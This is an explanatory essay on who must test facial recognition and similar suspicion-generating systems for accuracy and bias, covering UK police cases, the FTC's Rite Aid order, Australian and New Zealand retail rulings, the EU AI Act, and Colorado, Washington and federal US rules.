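The Home Office was slow to disclose the bias in the facial recognition technology. Ministers learned of it in October 2024, and the National Physical Laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The ICO did not hear until late November 2025. A week later, its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing" in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

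Jones (2025) explained in another ministerial answer, *Police*, that the Home Office, as provider of the system, commissioned the test so that the forces using it could assure themselves that they were meeting the equality duty. This division of labour is sensible because one good test of a shared system is better than 43 small ones, and each force still decides what to do with the results.

The duty governs how decisions are made, so it did not forbid police chiefs from reversing the higher threshold they had set in response to the findings, provided they properly considered the people who would be wrongly suspected. But each force has its own duty and cannot delegate it, so a chief constable could not simply cite the national decision and needed the force's own reasons for accepting the bias.

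The published response relied mainly on the existing human review, and the police reissued their training and guidance for it. In *Bridges* the court had held that human review could not replace finding out whether the software was biased. Here the police knew about the bias, so human review could at least reduce the harm if it worked.

In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that some investigators did not know that facial recognition search results were intelligence rather than evidence, and that some made too few other enquiries before acting. In a small number of cases, relying heavily on the results led to inappropriate action, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The inspectors also found that users uploaded blurred images and images with several faces.

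A replacement algorithm has been slow to arrive. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to test it in operations early in 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published in November, says forces can roll out a new algorithm from 2027.

Claims about the replacement algorithm have also become stronger. In 2025 the department said it had "no statistically significant bias", according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. The 2026 announcement calls it "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". The 2025 statement does not establish that the algorithm is highly accurate or without bias, so a force that relies on the newer wording should ask for the error rates behind it.

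### The law in late 2026

The second major court challenge to live face recognition failed on 21 April 2026. One claimant, Shaun Thompson, is a Black community worker. The Metropolitan Police stopped him near London Bridge in February 2024 after the software matched him to his brother. Officers doubted the match but still questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. He received a settlement over the force's earlier policy. Then he and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged its replacement.

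Thompson and Carlo argued that the new policy gave officers too much freedom to decide where to use the cameras. The judges, Holgate and Farbey, disagreed because the policy limits deployments to three kinds of operation and sets criteria for both watchlists and locations. South Wales Police had lacked such criteria, according to the High Court's summary, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that the force had neglected its equality duty, so the ruling does not change what *Bridges* decided on those points. Big Brother Watch is campaigning for an appeal, according to its *Facial recognition fight support the appeal*.

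The government wants to replace what it calls a "vast patchwork" of legal requirements. Its November 2026 plan would require rigorous, independent testing of police technologies for bias by age, gender and race. If a force broke the rules, a new watchdog could ask a court to stop it from using the technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) extends the proposed framework to other public bodies.

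Compulsory testing would remove one uncertainty in *Bridges*, because a force could no longer argue that an independent test was more than it could reasonably do. It would not by itself settle how large a gap between groups is acceptable, or whether a force must test again after a software update. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked how national technical standards would emerge and who would judge whether a particular use works.

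The government promises a separate legal code for shops. The commissioner, William Webster, asked how anyone would enforce it. When he wrote on 17 November 2026, the government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill in Parliament, so existing equality, human rights and data protection law still applied.

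## What the Rite Aid order requires of a deployer

The equality duty rarely applies to shops, but in the United States a consumer protection regulator has written detailed testing duties for one retailer. The drugstore chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of theft or other offences. The FTC's complaint (2023) alleged that Rite Aid used two vendors in turn and asked neither for test results. The first vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for false identifications, and small print on some of its alerts said the user bore the entire risk. The second vendor's alerts described each match as probable and advised discretion. Rite Aid piloted the system in a few stores without measuring how often its alerts were false. An internal presentation in favour of expansion listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

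Employees recorded thousands of false matches between December 2019 and July 2020, and one picture set off more than 900 alerts in five days. Staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. In another store, employees called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her to a picture of someone they described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

Rite Aid disputed the allegations, according to Progressive Grocer, but settled without admitting or denying them. A federal judge approved the settlement on 26 February 2024, and on 5 March the FTC issued the *Decision* that put the order into effect.

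### Why using an untested system can be unfair

The FTC relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices in any kind of commerce. A deception case requires a misleading claim, such as Workado's claim of 98% accuracy. Rite Aid had told its customers nothing about the system, so the FTC argued that using it was unfair.

A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Rite Aid's employees followed customers, searched them, accused them in front of their families and turned them away from a pharmacy. Customers could not avoid this because they did not know about the cameras, which Rite Aid had told employees not to reveal. The complaint simply asserts that the benefits did not outweigh the harm.

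The FTC defined the unfair practice as using face recognition without taking reasonable steps to deal with the risk of false alerts. The duty to test comes from the word "reasonable", because a company that sends employees to confront customers, and knows that its software makes mistakes, has to find out how often the software is wrong.

The duty in *Rite Aid* is narrower than the one in *Bridges*. South Wales Police broke the law whether or not its software was biased, while the FTC has to show that injury was at least likely. If an untested system made hardly any mistakes, the FTC would struggle to call its use unfair. But a shop cannot know how often its system makes mistakes until it tests it, so it still has a good reason to test.

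Commissioner Bedoya, one of the three who approved the case, read Section 5 more broadly in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (2023). In his view, any company that automates important decisions about people must take reasonable measures to identify and prevent foreseeable harm. That would cover an online retailer's fraud score as well as a facial recognition camera. The law firm Perkins Coie expected the FTC to keep using its unfairness authority to require safeguards on automated tools.

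### The written assessment

The FTC's *Decision and Order* bans Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores and online for five years. After that, Rite Aid may use it only with a monitoring programme in place. Other security systems that analyse people's bodies or behaviour, such as voice or gait recognition, must have such a programme from the start. A system needs the programme even if an employee reviews its alerts.

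The programme begins with a written assessment, which the company must complete before it first uses a system and repeat at least every 12 months. The assessment covers what happens to a customer after a wrong alert, how accurate the system was in tests and whether those tests resembled real use. It also covers the cameras, the staff's training and whether customers can avoid the system and still shop. The board must receive a copy every year.

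The company must also consider where it installs the system. About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in other areas. A store in one of those other areas was therefore about six times as likely to have the system. Even if the software had the same error rate for every group, Black, Asian and Latino customers would have faced more false accusations. The company can detect this disparity from a list of store addresses, but not by testing the model.

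### Tests with volunteers

Rite Aid must also test any system before use and at least once a year. The tests must involve volunteers who consent to the use of their biometric data, and must "materially replicate" the conditions of real use, including the cameras and the employees' role. The company would need something closer to the Cambridge test in Chelmsford, because a NIST result from stored photographs would not be enough.

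To find out how many outputs are wrong, the company must assess how far it can verify them with evidence that does not come from another biometric system. The FTC gives an identity document as an example. Agreement between two algorithms, which is part of Facewatch's method, would not count. It is less clear whether an employee's opinion that two faces look alike would count, but the example suggests that the FTC wanted stronger evidence.

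The order does not specify what the error rate should be a percentage of. This matters a great deal because the share of alerts that are wrong depends on what proportion of the people scanned are on the watchlist. Suppose a shop puts 100 volunteers on its watchlist and sends them in with 100 unlisted ones. At the National Physical Laboratory's rates for Corsight's software, with 18,000 images on the list, the shop would get about 89 correct alerts and almost certainly no false ones. Over many such tests, 0.02% of alerts would be wrong. In the earlier example, where two of every 10,000 passers-by were on the list, about half of the same software's alerts were wrong.

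To replicate that crowd, the shop would need about 5,000 unlisted volunteers for each listed one, so it is more practical to measure the true and false positive identification rates separately and combine them with the shop's own base rate.

The company must also measure any statistically significant differences in error rates by race, sex, age, disability and similar characteristics, including combinations of them. A small test will rarely find such differences. If the false positive identification rate is 1 in 5,700 for one group and twice that for another, a tester needs about 130,000 passes by the camera from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A much longer test watchlist would reduce that number, but a retailer that sends 50 people from each group past the camera would learn almost nothing about false alerts. It could still truthfully report no significant difference,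 because the order sets no minimum test size.

### Records, images and staff

For each alert, Rite Aid must record any judgment it makes about whether the alert was wrong, and what employees did in response. But the order does not clearly require the company to reach a judgment on every alert. Rite Aid's second system had a button for recording outcomes, and staff left about two-thirds of alerts unresolved even though company policy required them to use it.

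Rite Aid must have a reasonable basis for adding each person to its watchlist. The complaint alleges that the company trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". Rite Aid must review the watchlist at least once a month and remove any image that lacks a reasonable basis, fails written quality standards or has led to two or more wrong alerts.

The two-error rule affects shared lists far more than local ones. At the laboratory's rates, an average entry on a list of 18,000 sets off one false alert in about 103 million passes. In a single shop with 10,000 visitors a week, that is about one every 200 years. In a chain of 200 such shops sharing the list, an average entry would reach two false alerts in about two years. Entries for faces that resemble many others would reach the limit much sooner, so the rule removes the entries that cause the most false alerts first. The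 rule works only if employees find out which alerts were wrong.

The order requires everyone who operates the system to be trained at least once a year. Rite Aid's earlier policy called for one or two hours of training, often spent on how to use the website and app, and the company rarely checked that anyone had attended. The new training must cover how to judge a match, which images are too poor to use, what makes the software less accurate and how automation bias affects reviewers. Yearly training may not help much, since even daily practice did not help the passport officers.

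The order also requires a yearly review of what employees did, which may be more useful. When the instructions for an alert were only to observe a customer or offer help, Rite Aid's employees recorded asking the customer to leave more often than they recorded observing. The company could have seen this in its own records and retrained the staff or taken away their access.

### What the shop must tell the customer

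Besides putting up signs, Rite Aid must write to people when it adds them to the watchlist, explain why, and tell them how to complain and how to get a copy of the picture. Such a letter might have told a customer like Byron Long about a false allegation before an employee repeated it in front of other shoppers. But shops often do not know the names of the people they list. In July 2020 most of Rite Aid's entries had no name, so the company could not have written to those people. The order excuses Rite Aid from giving notice if safety concerns or the nature of the incident make it impossible.

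Rite Aid can more easily notify a customer it acts against, because the customer is in the shop. If Rite Aid acts on an alert in a way that could harm someone, it must give that person written notice beforehand or, if that is not feasible, at the time. The notice must give the time and place of the alert and explain how it led to the action. The same exception for safety and the nature of the incident applies.

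Rite Aid must acknowledge a complaint within seven days and answer it within another 30. The answer must state whether the alert was wrong and how the company knows. Rite Aid must also investigate whether its employees responded properly. That requirement would have helped Warren Rajah, whom Sainsbury's referred to Facewatch after its managers approached the wrong man. A shop under this order cannot close a complaint merely because the software correctly matched someone else.

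### Training data and the vendor's contract

The order also requires Rite Aid to review how the vendor built the model. Rite Aid must examine where the training data came from and how the vendor collected them. It must also assess how closely the data resemble the images from its own stores, and how well they represent its customers by race, ethnicity, gender, sex, age and disability.

Rite Aid cannot do this assessment without the vendor, so the order also requires it to hire only service providers capable of complying. Its contracts must oblige them to hand over "all information and materials necessary" for the assessment. NEC's claim of commercial secrecy in *Bridges* would not satisfy these requirements.

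If a vendor refuses to sign such a contract, Rite Aid has to find another vendor or do without one, because the order makes no exception for trade secrets. But the order does not prevent the vendor from asking Rite Aid to keep the information confidential.

If the vendor signs and later withholds the information, Rite Aid can sue for breach of contract. The FTC cannot enforce this part of the order against the vendor, which is not a party to it. Rite Aid may use the system only while it maintains the programme, so on a strict reading it has to switch the system off if the vendor's refusal leaves it unable to complete the yearly assessment. The vendor would then lose a customer.

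The assessment is harder to complete when the vendor does not have the information. Facewatch runs Amazon's software beside its own, and a contract between a shop and Facewatch would not oblige Amazon to disclose anything. Many developers will never have recorded which people in their training images had a disability. The order does not specify whether "unknown" is an acceptable entry in the assessment. Accepting it in every case would let vendors withhold information by claiming ignorance, but hardly any model would qualify if it were never accepted. A sensible compromise would be to accept "unknown" where the vendor can show that no record exists, and to test the system more thoroughly on the people whose details are missing.

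A vendor may also overstate its training data, as the FTC alleged IntelliVision did. The order does not require Rite Aid to check a vendor's description of that data against the data itself.

The review of training data is therefore most useful as a guide to what to test. If a vendor discloses that few people over 70 were in the training set, a pharmacy knows it should recruit older volunteers for its tests. Good test results would be useful even if the vendor disclosed nothing. But the order requires both the review and the testing, so it could make a pharmacy reject excellent software whose vendor won't disclose its training data and choose mediocre software from a vendor that will.

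Few shops could obtain such a contract on their own. Rite Aid had more than 1,900 pharmacies in 2023, according to Progressive Grocer, and could threaten to take a large account elsewhere. An owner of three shops has no such leverage unless other buyers demand the same information or the law requires it.

### When the company must switch off

Rite Aid may not start or keep using a system unless it has "competent and reliable scientific evidence" that the outputs are likely to be accurate. The FTC has long used that phrase in advertising cases, such as those over health claims. Here it means enough objective tests to support the conclusion, done by qualified people using methods their profession accepts. A vendor's accuracy percentage without the test behind it would not meet this standard, and neither would the 50-person group comparison.

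"Likely to be accurate" could mean that an alert is more likely right than wrong. The complaint supports this reading by alleging that Rite Aid had no reasonable basis to believe that "any given match alert was likely to be accurate". The clause would then require a positive predictive value above 50%. In the earlier crowd, Corsight's software would barely pass at the laboratory's detection rate and fail at Cambridge's, where only 37% of alerts were correct. No laboratory could certify a system under this reading, because the positive predictive value depends on how many listed people visit the shop. The order does not explicitly adopt this reading, and a company could argue that low error rates in a test are enough.

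Even with good evidence that a system is accurate, Rite Aid must shut it down if it has reason to believe that wrong alerts risk causing substantial injury, discrimination or severe emotional distress, and if changes to the programme do not substantially remove the risk in time. Read literally, this would stop most shops from confronting anyone based on an alert, because even a rare false accusation can cause severe distress, although the word "substantially" allows some risk to remain.

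Rite Aid itself decides whether it has met these conditions. Its chief executive must certify compliance with the whole order every year, and the FTC can demand records within 14 days. The order requires an outside assessor to review the data security programme every two years without relying mainly on what management says, but it requires no such review of the biometric programme, so nobody independent has to repeat the tests. Bedoya wrote that companies that break the law with such systems in future should be ready to accept an independent assessor.

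### What became of Rite Aid and its order

The order binds only Rite Aid and includes no fine or compensation for customers. The court did not rule on whether Rite Aid's conduct was unfair, and the order is not a precedent that other retailers must follow. Bedoya called it a baseline for the industry, which makes it useful evidence of what the FTC considered reasonable in 2023.

Rite Aid was already in bankruptcy when it settled. It filed for bankruptcy again in May 2025 and closed its last stores that October. The order's ban on face recognition was due to end in March 2029, so the company never tested a system under the order, and nobody knows whether a vendor would have handed over its training data.

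By then the FTC had begun to reconsider its older cases. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the FTC to review all its final orders and seek to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, the first result of that review, according to Inside Privacy. The order had banned Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, from offering a service for generating customer reviews. The FTC's case page for Rite Aid showed no similar step in January 2026. The FTC could still reopen the Rite Aid order if it decided the public interest required it, but Rite Aid has no stores, so the order places little burden on innovation.

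The FTC's reasoning in setting aside the Rytr order matters more to other retailers. Its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* found that the original complaint against Rytr had not shown that consumers were injured or likely to be, or that anyone had published a false review written with the tool. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* concludes that the agency will now require evidence of consumer harm before it alleges unfairness. The Rite Aid complaint easily meets that requirement because it alleges searches, expulsions and calls to the police.

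The Rite Aid complaint is weakest in comparing harms with benefits. The FTC faulted the Rytr complaint for asserting, without evidence, that the tool had almost no legitimate use, and the Rite Aid complaint likewise gives no figures on whether face recognition reduced theft or violence. The best answer is that the FTC objected to using the system without precautions, so the relevant benefit is whatever Rite Aid gained by skipping the tests, which was probably little more than what they would have cost.

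The requirement to compare groups has lost more of its support. Morrison Foerster's *The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus* described the case as the first in which the FTC used its authority against algorithmic bias. In August 2026 the agency stopped bringing cases over disparate impact, meaning practices that harm one group more than others without intent to discriminate (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The FTC's reasons, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, are that such cases exceed its authority and in effect make companies base decisions on race. The agency will not pursue claims of "unfair discrimination" either, according to Auto Remarketing's *Additional insight into FTC’s move involving disparate impact from Hudson Cook* (2026).

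The FTC is now unlikely to act against a retailer just because its software mistakes Black customers for thieves more often than white ones, but it could still act over the false accusations themselves. The unfairness count against Rite Aid does not mention race, and a customer whom staff wrongly throw out is injured whichever group she belongs to. Comparing groups would also show a retailer where most of its false accusations come from, so the comparison is worthwhile even for a company that cares only about the total.

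### Retailers in Australia and New Zealand

Australian regulators instead considered whether a shop may collect images of everyone's face at all. In November 2024 the Privacy Commissioner published a finding that the hardware chain Bunnings had broken privacy law by using face recognition in 63 stores between 2018 and 2021. In February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal partly reversed this finding. It held that Bunnings could use the system without customers' consent to combat serious retail crime and protect people from violence, but agreed that Bunnings had not properly told customers about it.

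Kmart used face recognition in 28 Australian stores between 2020 and 2022 to catch people making fraudulent returns. The commissioner ruled against the company in September 2025, finding that scanning every customer was a disproportionate response to refund fraud.

The error rate affects whether a shop can justify scanning every visitor, though it was not the central issue in either case. The shop has to justify the scanning by the harm it prevents, which is difficult if it does not know how many offenders the system finds or how many innocent people it flags. The purpose also matters, because the risk of a false alert may be acceptable when the shop is looking for violent offenders but not when it is looking for refund fraud.

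New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner had better evidence, because Foodstuffs North Island compared the supermarkets in its 2024 face recognition trial with others that did not use the technology. An evaluation estimated that the system reduced serious harmful behaviour by 16%. The commissioner found that the trial complied with the Privacy Act, largely because of its safeguards, and recommended further improvements. A retailer facing an unfairness case in the United States would want this kind of evidence of benefit, which the Rite Aid complaint lacks.

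The trial's error rate depends heavily on whether it is measured against scans or alerts. Of the 1,742 alerts, 534 did not become confirmed matches, which is about one in 420,000 scans but 31% of alerts. If the confirmed matches were all correct, the system would pass the test that an alert should be more likely right than wrong. Even so, staff accused an innocent customer in Rotorua in April 2024, which Foodstuffs blamed on human error.

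The supermarkets' rules for listing people and for checking and recording alerts already meet several of the conditions in the Rite Aid order. The supermarkets would have more trouble with the gap in the vendor's training data for New Zealand's population. Under the order, Foodstuffs would have to record that gap, test the system on Māori and Pacific volunteers, and decide whether the results were good enough to continue. It would also have to find out how many of the 1,208 confirmed matches were right, because the employees who confirmed them compared two pictures and did not necessarily see an identity document.

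## How statutes divide testing and disclosure between vendor and deployer

The Rite Aid order required one retailer both to test its system and to tell people about alerts. Laws that apply to many deployers divide these duties. The EU's AI Act makes the vendor test for accuracy. Colorado passed a law that would have made deployers assess their systems for discrimination, then replaced it with requirements to inform people about decisions. Washington State's law and the US federal rules cover only public agencies, but they directly address models that the deployer cannot inspect.

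### The vendor's tests under the EU AI Act

The AI Act calls the vendor a "provider" and applies most of its rules only to systems it classes as high-risk. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with this year's changes marked. Before selling a high-risk system, the vendor must test it against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. The system's data must suit the places and people it is meant for, and its accuracy must be "appropriate", though the Act sets no minimum.

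Article 13 requires the vendor to pass its test results on to the deployer. The vendor's instructions must state the accuracy the deployer can expect, the metrics the vendor used and any known factors that reduce accuracy. "When appropriate", they must also cover performance on particular groups and describe the training data. A vendor could still advertise 99.98% accuracy, but its instructions would have to name the metric, so a shop could tell whether the figure was a percentage of alerts or of visitors.

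The shop still has to combine the vendor's error rates with its own base rate to learn what share of its alerts will be correct, and the Act doesn't expressly require that calculation.

The Act does more to regulate vendors that rely on other vendors. Article 25 requires the provider to have a written agreement with any company that supplies part of the system, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. A company that resells Amazon's face recognition under its own name would need such an agreement with Amazon. The reseller's contract with a shop that uses the system could not take its place.

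Under the Act, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it. Moving the threshold within the range the vendor assessed should not count as a substantial modification, but moving it far outside that range might. The original vendor must give the new provider technical documents, known failure modes and access for testing. An ordinary deployer that wants to check the system has no such right.

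### Which suspicion systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Applied to the systems in earlier sections, it gives roughly these results:

| System | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition in a shop | Yes | The list includes remote biometric identification by any deployer |
| Police face search | Yes | The same entry applies |
| Exam monitoring software | Yes | The list includes detecting prohibited behaviour during tests |
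| AI-writing detector for coursework | Unclear | An essay written at home may not be a "test", but evaluating learning outcomes is also listed |
| Benefit agency's fraud score | Probably | The list includes evaluating eligibility and reclaiming benefits |
| Bank's payment-fraud monitoring | No | The credit-scoring entry excludes financial fraud detection, and no other entry fits |
| Gun detector on school cameras | Probably not | It looks for objects, though one that dispatches police might qualify |
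| Self-checkout camera | Probably not | It watches for unscanned goods, though one that infers intentions from body movements might qualify |

A listed system that profiles people, for example by scoring each benefit claimant, is high-risk even if it only prepares for a human assessment. If a listed system does not profile people, the vendor can argue that such preparatory work is not high-risk. The fraud exception applies only to the entry on credit scoring, so it is available to banks but not to benefit agencies.

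The exception leaves a large gap. A credit-scoring system that leads a bank to refuse someone a loan is high-risk, but a fraud-detection system that leads the bank to freeze her account by mistake is not, even though the freeze may harm her more by stopping her from paying the rent. Banks have to monitor payments under other laws, and lawmakers may not have wanted to help fraudsters learn how the monitoring works. That concern is a reason to limit what a bank tells its customers, but not to excuse the vendor from testing.

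### What the EU deployer must do

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the vendor's instructions and assign trained people with enough authority to oversee the system. Deployers must also monitor how the system operates and keep its logs for at least six months, unless data protection law provides otherwise. For face recognition, the logs must include the image that led to each match and identify the people who verified it. A supermarket could use these logs to check whether the same innocent customer kept setting off alerts. The New Zealand chain's emails can't be used for that check.

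Deployers must also ensure that the input data they control are relevant and "sufficiently representative". For a shop, those data include its camera footage and watchlist photographs. This duty would cover a blurred thumbnail, but would less clearly cover an entry like Byron Long's, which paired a good photograph with a false allegation. Data protection law, which requires accurate records, is a better basis for challenging that entry.

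Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. This does not clearly entitle a customer to hear about each alert, so a shop might argue that a sign at the entrance is enough. Police have further duties. They generally need authorisation, within 48 hours at the latest, to search recorded footage for a suspect, although the first identification of a potential suspect can be exempt. They may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the result of such a search.

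Article 14(5) adds that nobody may act on a face recognition match until at least two competent, trained people have separately verified it. EU or national law can exempt police and border agencies, but not shops. How much the second check helps depends on how independent the two judgments are. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that half of all alerts are false and that an employee approves 95% of correct alerts and half of false ones. After one check, about a third of the approved alerts are wrong. A second check lowers this to about a fifth if the two employees' mistakes are unrelated, but changes nothing if the second employee always agrees with the first. A shop should therefore hide the first verdict from the second employee. Neither check would have helped Warren Rajah, because the match was correct but staff approached the wrong man.

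Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm, the human oversight, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A benefit agency therefore must do the assessment, while a supermarket that scans every customer ordinarily does not have to. The agency may rely on the vendor's assessment and need not run its own test.

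Article 86 gives a person the right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. A ban from the only supermarket in a village might qualify, but a request to see a receipt probably would not.

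The Act's division of testing makes sense for the model itself, because one large test by the vendor is better than many small ones by shops. It works less well for everything the shop adds. Corsight's software found 89% of listed people in a laboratory's video and 50.7% on the street in Chelmsford. An EU deployer in Essex Police's position could follow instructions that accurately reported the laboratory figure and never learn the street figure.

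### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of these duties for the systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time.

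That is largely right for deployers of systems that generate suspicion about people. The regulation did not amend Articles 13, 14 or 26. Its only change to Article 27 lets a deployer refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating it. The regulation also relaxed a separate duty to train staff about AI, so deployers must support their employees' knowledge but need not guarantee any particular level.

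A new Article 4a could matter more for testing. It lets deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data would not work. Previously, a supermarket that wanted to compare false alerts between groups had a weaker legal basis for recording customers' ethnicity. The article expressly does not require deployers to make this comparison.

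The postponement also leaves unclear when the right to an explanation in Article 86 takes effect. The postponement covers only certain chapters and sections of the Act, and Article 86 is in a different chapter, so formally the right has applied since August 2026. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems do not apply until December 2027. A person who demanded an explanation before then would have an argument but could not be sure of winning.

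### Colorado repeals its duty to assess

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, came closer to making deployers test the systems they use. It would have required them to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, run a risk-management programme and complete impact assessments. Businesses criticised these obligations as too broad, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid the state, as Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports.

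The act never took effect. It was due to start on 30 June 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The attorney general had also confirmed he would not enforce it that summer (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). On 14 May the governor signed its replacement, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

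The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the assessments. A deployer must give notice before it uses a covered system, which can be a public notice posted prominently. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the system played. The person can ask for the name of the system and its vendor, and the kinds and sources of data it used.

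The person can also correct false personal data, but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". For example, a student could correct a record that listed the wrong essay under her name, but not a score of 98% "AI-written". She could still ask for human review.

Colorado defines that review well. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence and not default to the system's output. These requirements would stop a university from rejecting an appeal by running the essay through the same detector again. But the deployer only has to offer the review "to the extent commercially reasonable", so a person's access to it may depend on what the deployer can afford.

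The vendor must disclose intended uses, known limitations and, as far as it knows them, the categories of training data. It must also tell deployers about updates likely to affect performance. The act does not list error rates among the required disclosures. A vendor that has never compared error rates between groups has no known limitation of that kind to report, so the act gives it little reason to make the comparison. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal refused to let a party benefit from this kind of ignorance.

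Another clause partly offsets that by dividing fault in a discrimination case between vendor and deployer. Neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination. A vendor that might have to pay for biased software has a reason to test it. The act creates no new right to sue, so the person affected would still need to prove discrimination under other laws.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix a violation. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the act in its first year and assumed the department would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

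### Whether a shop's alert is a "consequential decision"

The new Colorado rights apply only to a "consequential decision", which must concern education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. Shopping is not on the list, so a Colorado supermarket that throws out an innocent customer because of a face match owes her no notice, explanation or review under this act.

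The act largely exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, which normally include pharmacy chains like Rite Aid. A pharmacy would therefore owe patients only a general notice that it uses such technology, even though a customer turned away at the door may lose access to her medicine.

A shop's own employees have a better claim, because if software flags a cashier as a thief and the shop dismisses her, the decision concerns employment. The shop might reply that the act excludes activities related to fraud prevention. The exclusion lists examples, such as checking identities and monitoring, and ends with "reporting controls required under state or federal law". The words "required under state or federal law" could limit the whole exclusion or only the reporting controls. If they limit the whole exclusion, it covers only systems that the law requires. Otherwise,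 it covers fraud prevention of every kind, including a benefit agency's fraud score.

The narrow reading fits the act's purpose better, because the broad one would remove protection from people claiming benefits, which the act lists among essential services. Much of banks' monitoring would not be covered under either reading, because the act separately excludes controls against money laundering. The clearest case still covered is a student who loses a university place after an AI-writing alert.

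### Washington's testing interface

Washington State took another approach in a 2020 face recognition law, most of which took effect in July 2021. The law, chapter 43.386 of the state code, covers state and local agencies but not shops. An agency that uses face recognition must require its vendor to provide an application programming interface (a channel through which other software can send images and receive results) or an equivalent. Either must allow "legitimate, independent, and reasonable" tests of accuracy and of unfair differences in performance between groups.

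The vendor does not have to reveal proprietary data, so a claim of commercial secrecy like NEC's in *Bridges* would not block a test. If an independent test finds material unfair differences, the vendor must develop and carry out a plan to reduce them within 90 days of receiving the results.

The tester must give the vendor enough of the method and data to reproduce the test in full. This is fair to a vendor that suspects a mistake, but it also gives the vendor the test faces. If the vendor trains on them, its software will look better than it is when tested on the same faces again. Testers should therefore keep a second set of faces in reserve. They also need their volunteers' consent to share the pictures with a company.

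Testing through an interface covers the model but not the agency's cameras, staff or watchlist. Washington addresses some of this by separately requiring agencies to test face recognition systems in operational conditions before using them for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. However, no provision requires anyone to use the interface, so a model could go years without an independent test if no university or campaign group pays for one.

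The agency must also publish a report on the system every two years that covers false matches and how it will deal with any independently determined error rate above 1%. The law does not specify what the 1% is a percentage of. The threshold would be far too lenient if it referred to the false positive identification rate of a live camera. In the earlier crowd of 10,000 with two listed people, a rate of 1% would produce about 100 false alerts and fewer than two correct ones. Washington agencies rarely face that situation, because they need a warrant, a court order or an emergency to use live face recognition.

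The rules remain in force. Counsel Stack's *Performance differences across subpopulations* (2026) reproduces the interface requirement from the current code, and Washington's state technology agency has a page where state agencies must file notice before they obtain such a system. Shops could benefit indirectly if they buy the same version that a vendor sells to a sheriff, because the sale to the sheriff requires the vendor to let independent testers examine it.

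### Federal agencies that cannot see the model

OMB, the White House's budget office, set the current rules for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. The rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used to identify criminal suspects, detect weapons for law enforcement, search for faces in public places or detect benefit fraud. It therefore covers several systems that the EU and Colorado laws exclude or may not cover.

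A federal agency must test such a system before using it, even if the vendor keeps the code, model or data secret. An agency without access to these must test another way, for example by querying the system and observing the outputs, or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. If the vendor runs the test, the agency should withhold the correct answers from it. The memorandum also warns agencies to make sure that vendors do not train on the test data.

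The agency must then complete an impact assessment, have someone who did not help develop the system review the assessment, and have a named official accept the remaining risk in writing. People affected must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Agencies had a year to comply and must stop any high-impact use that does not meet the requirements.

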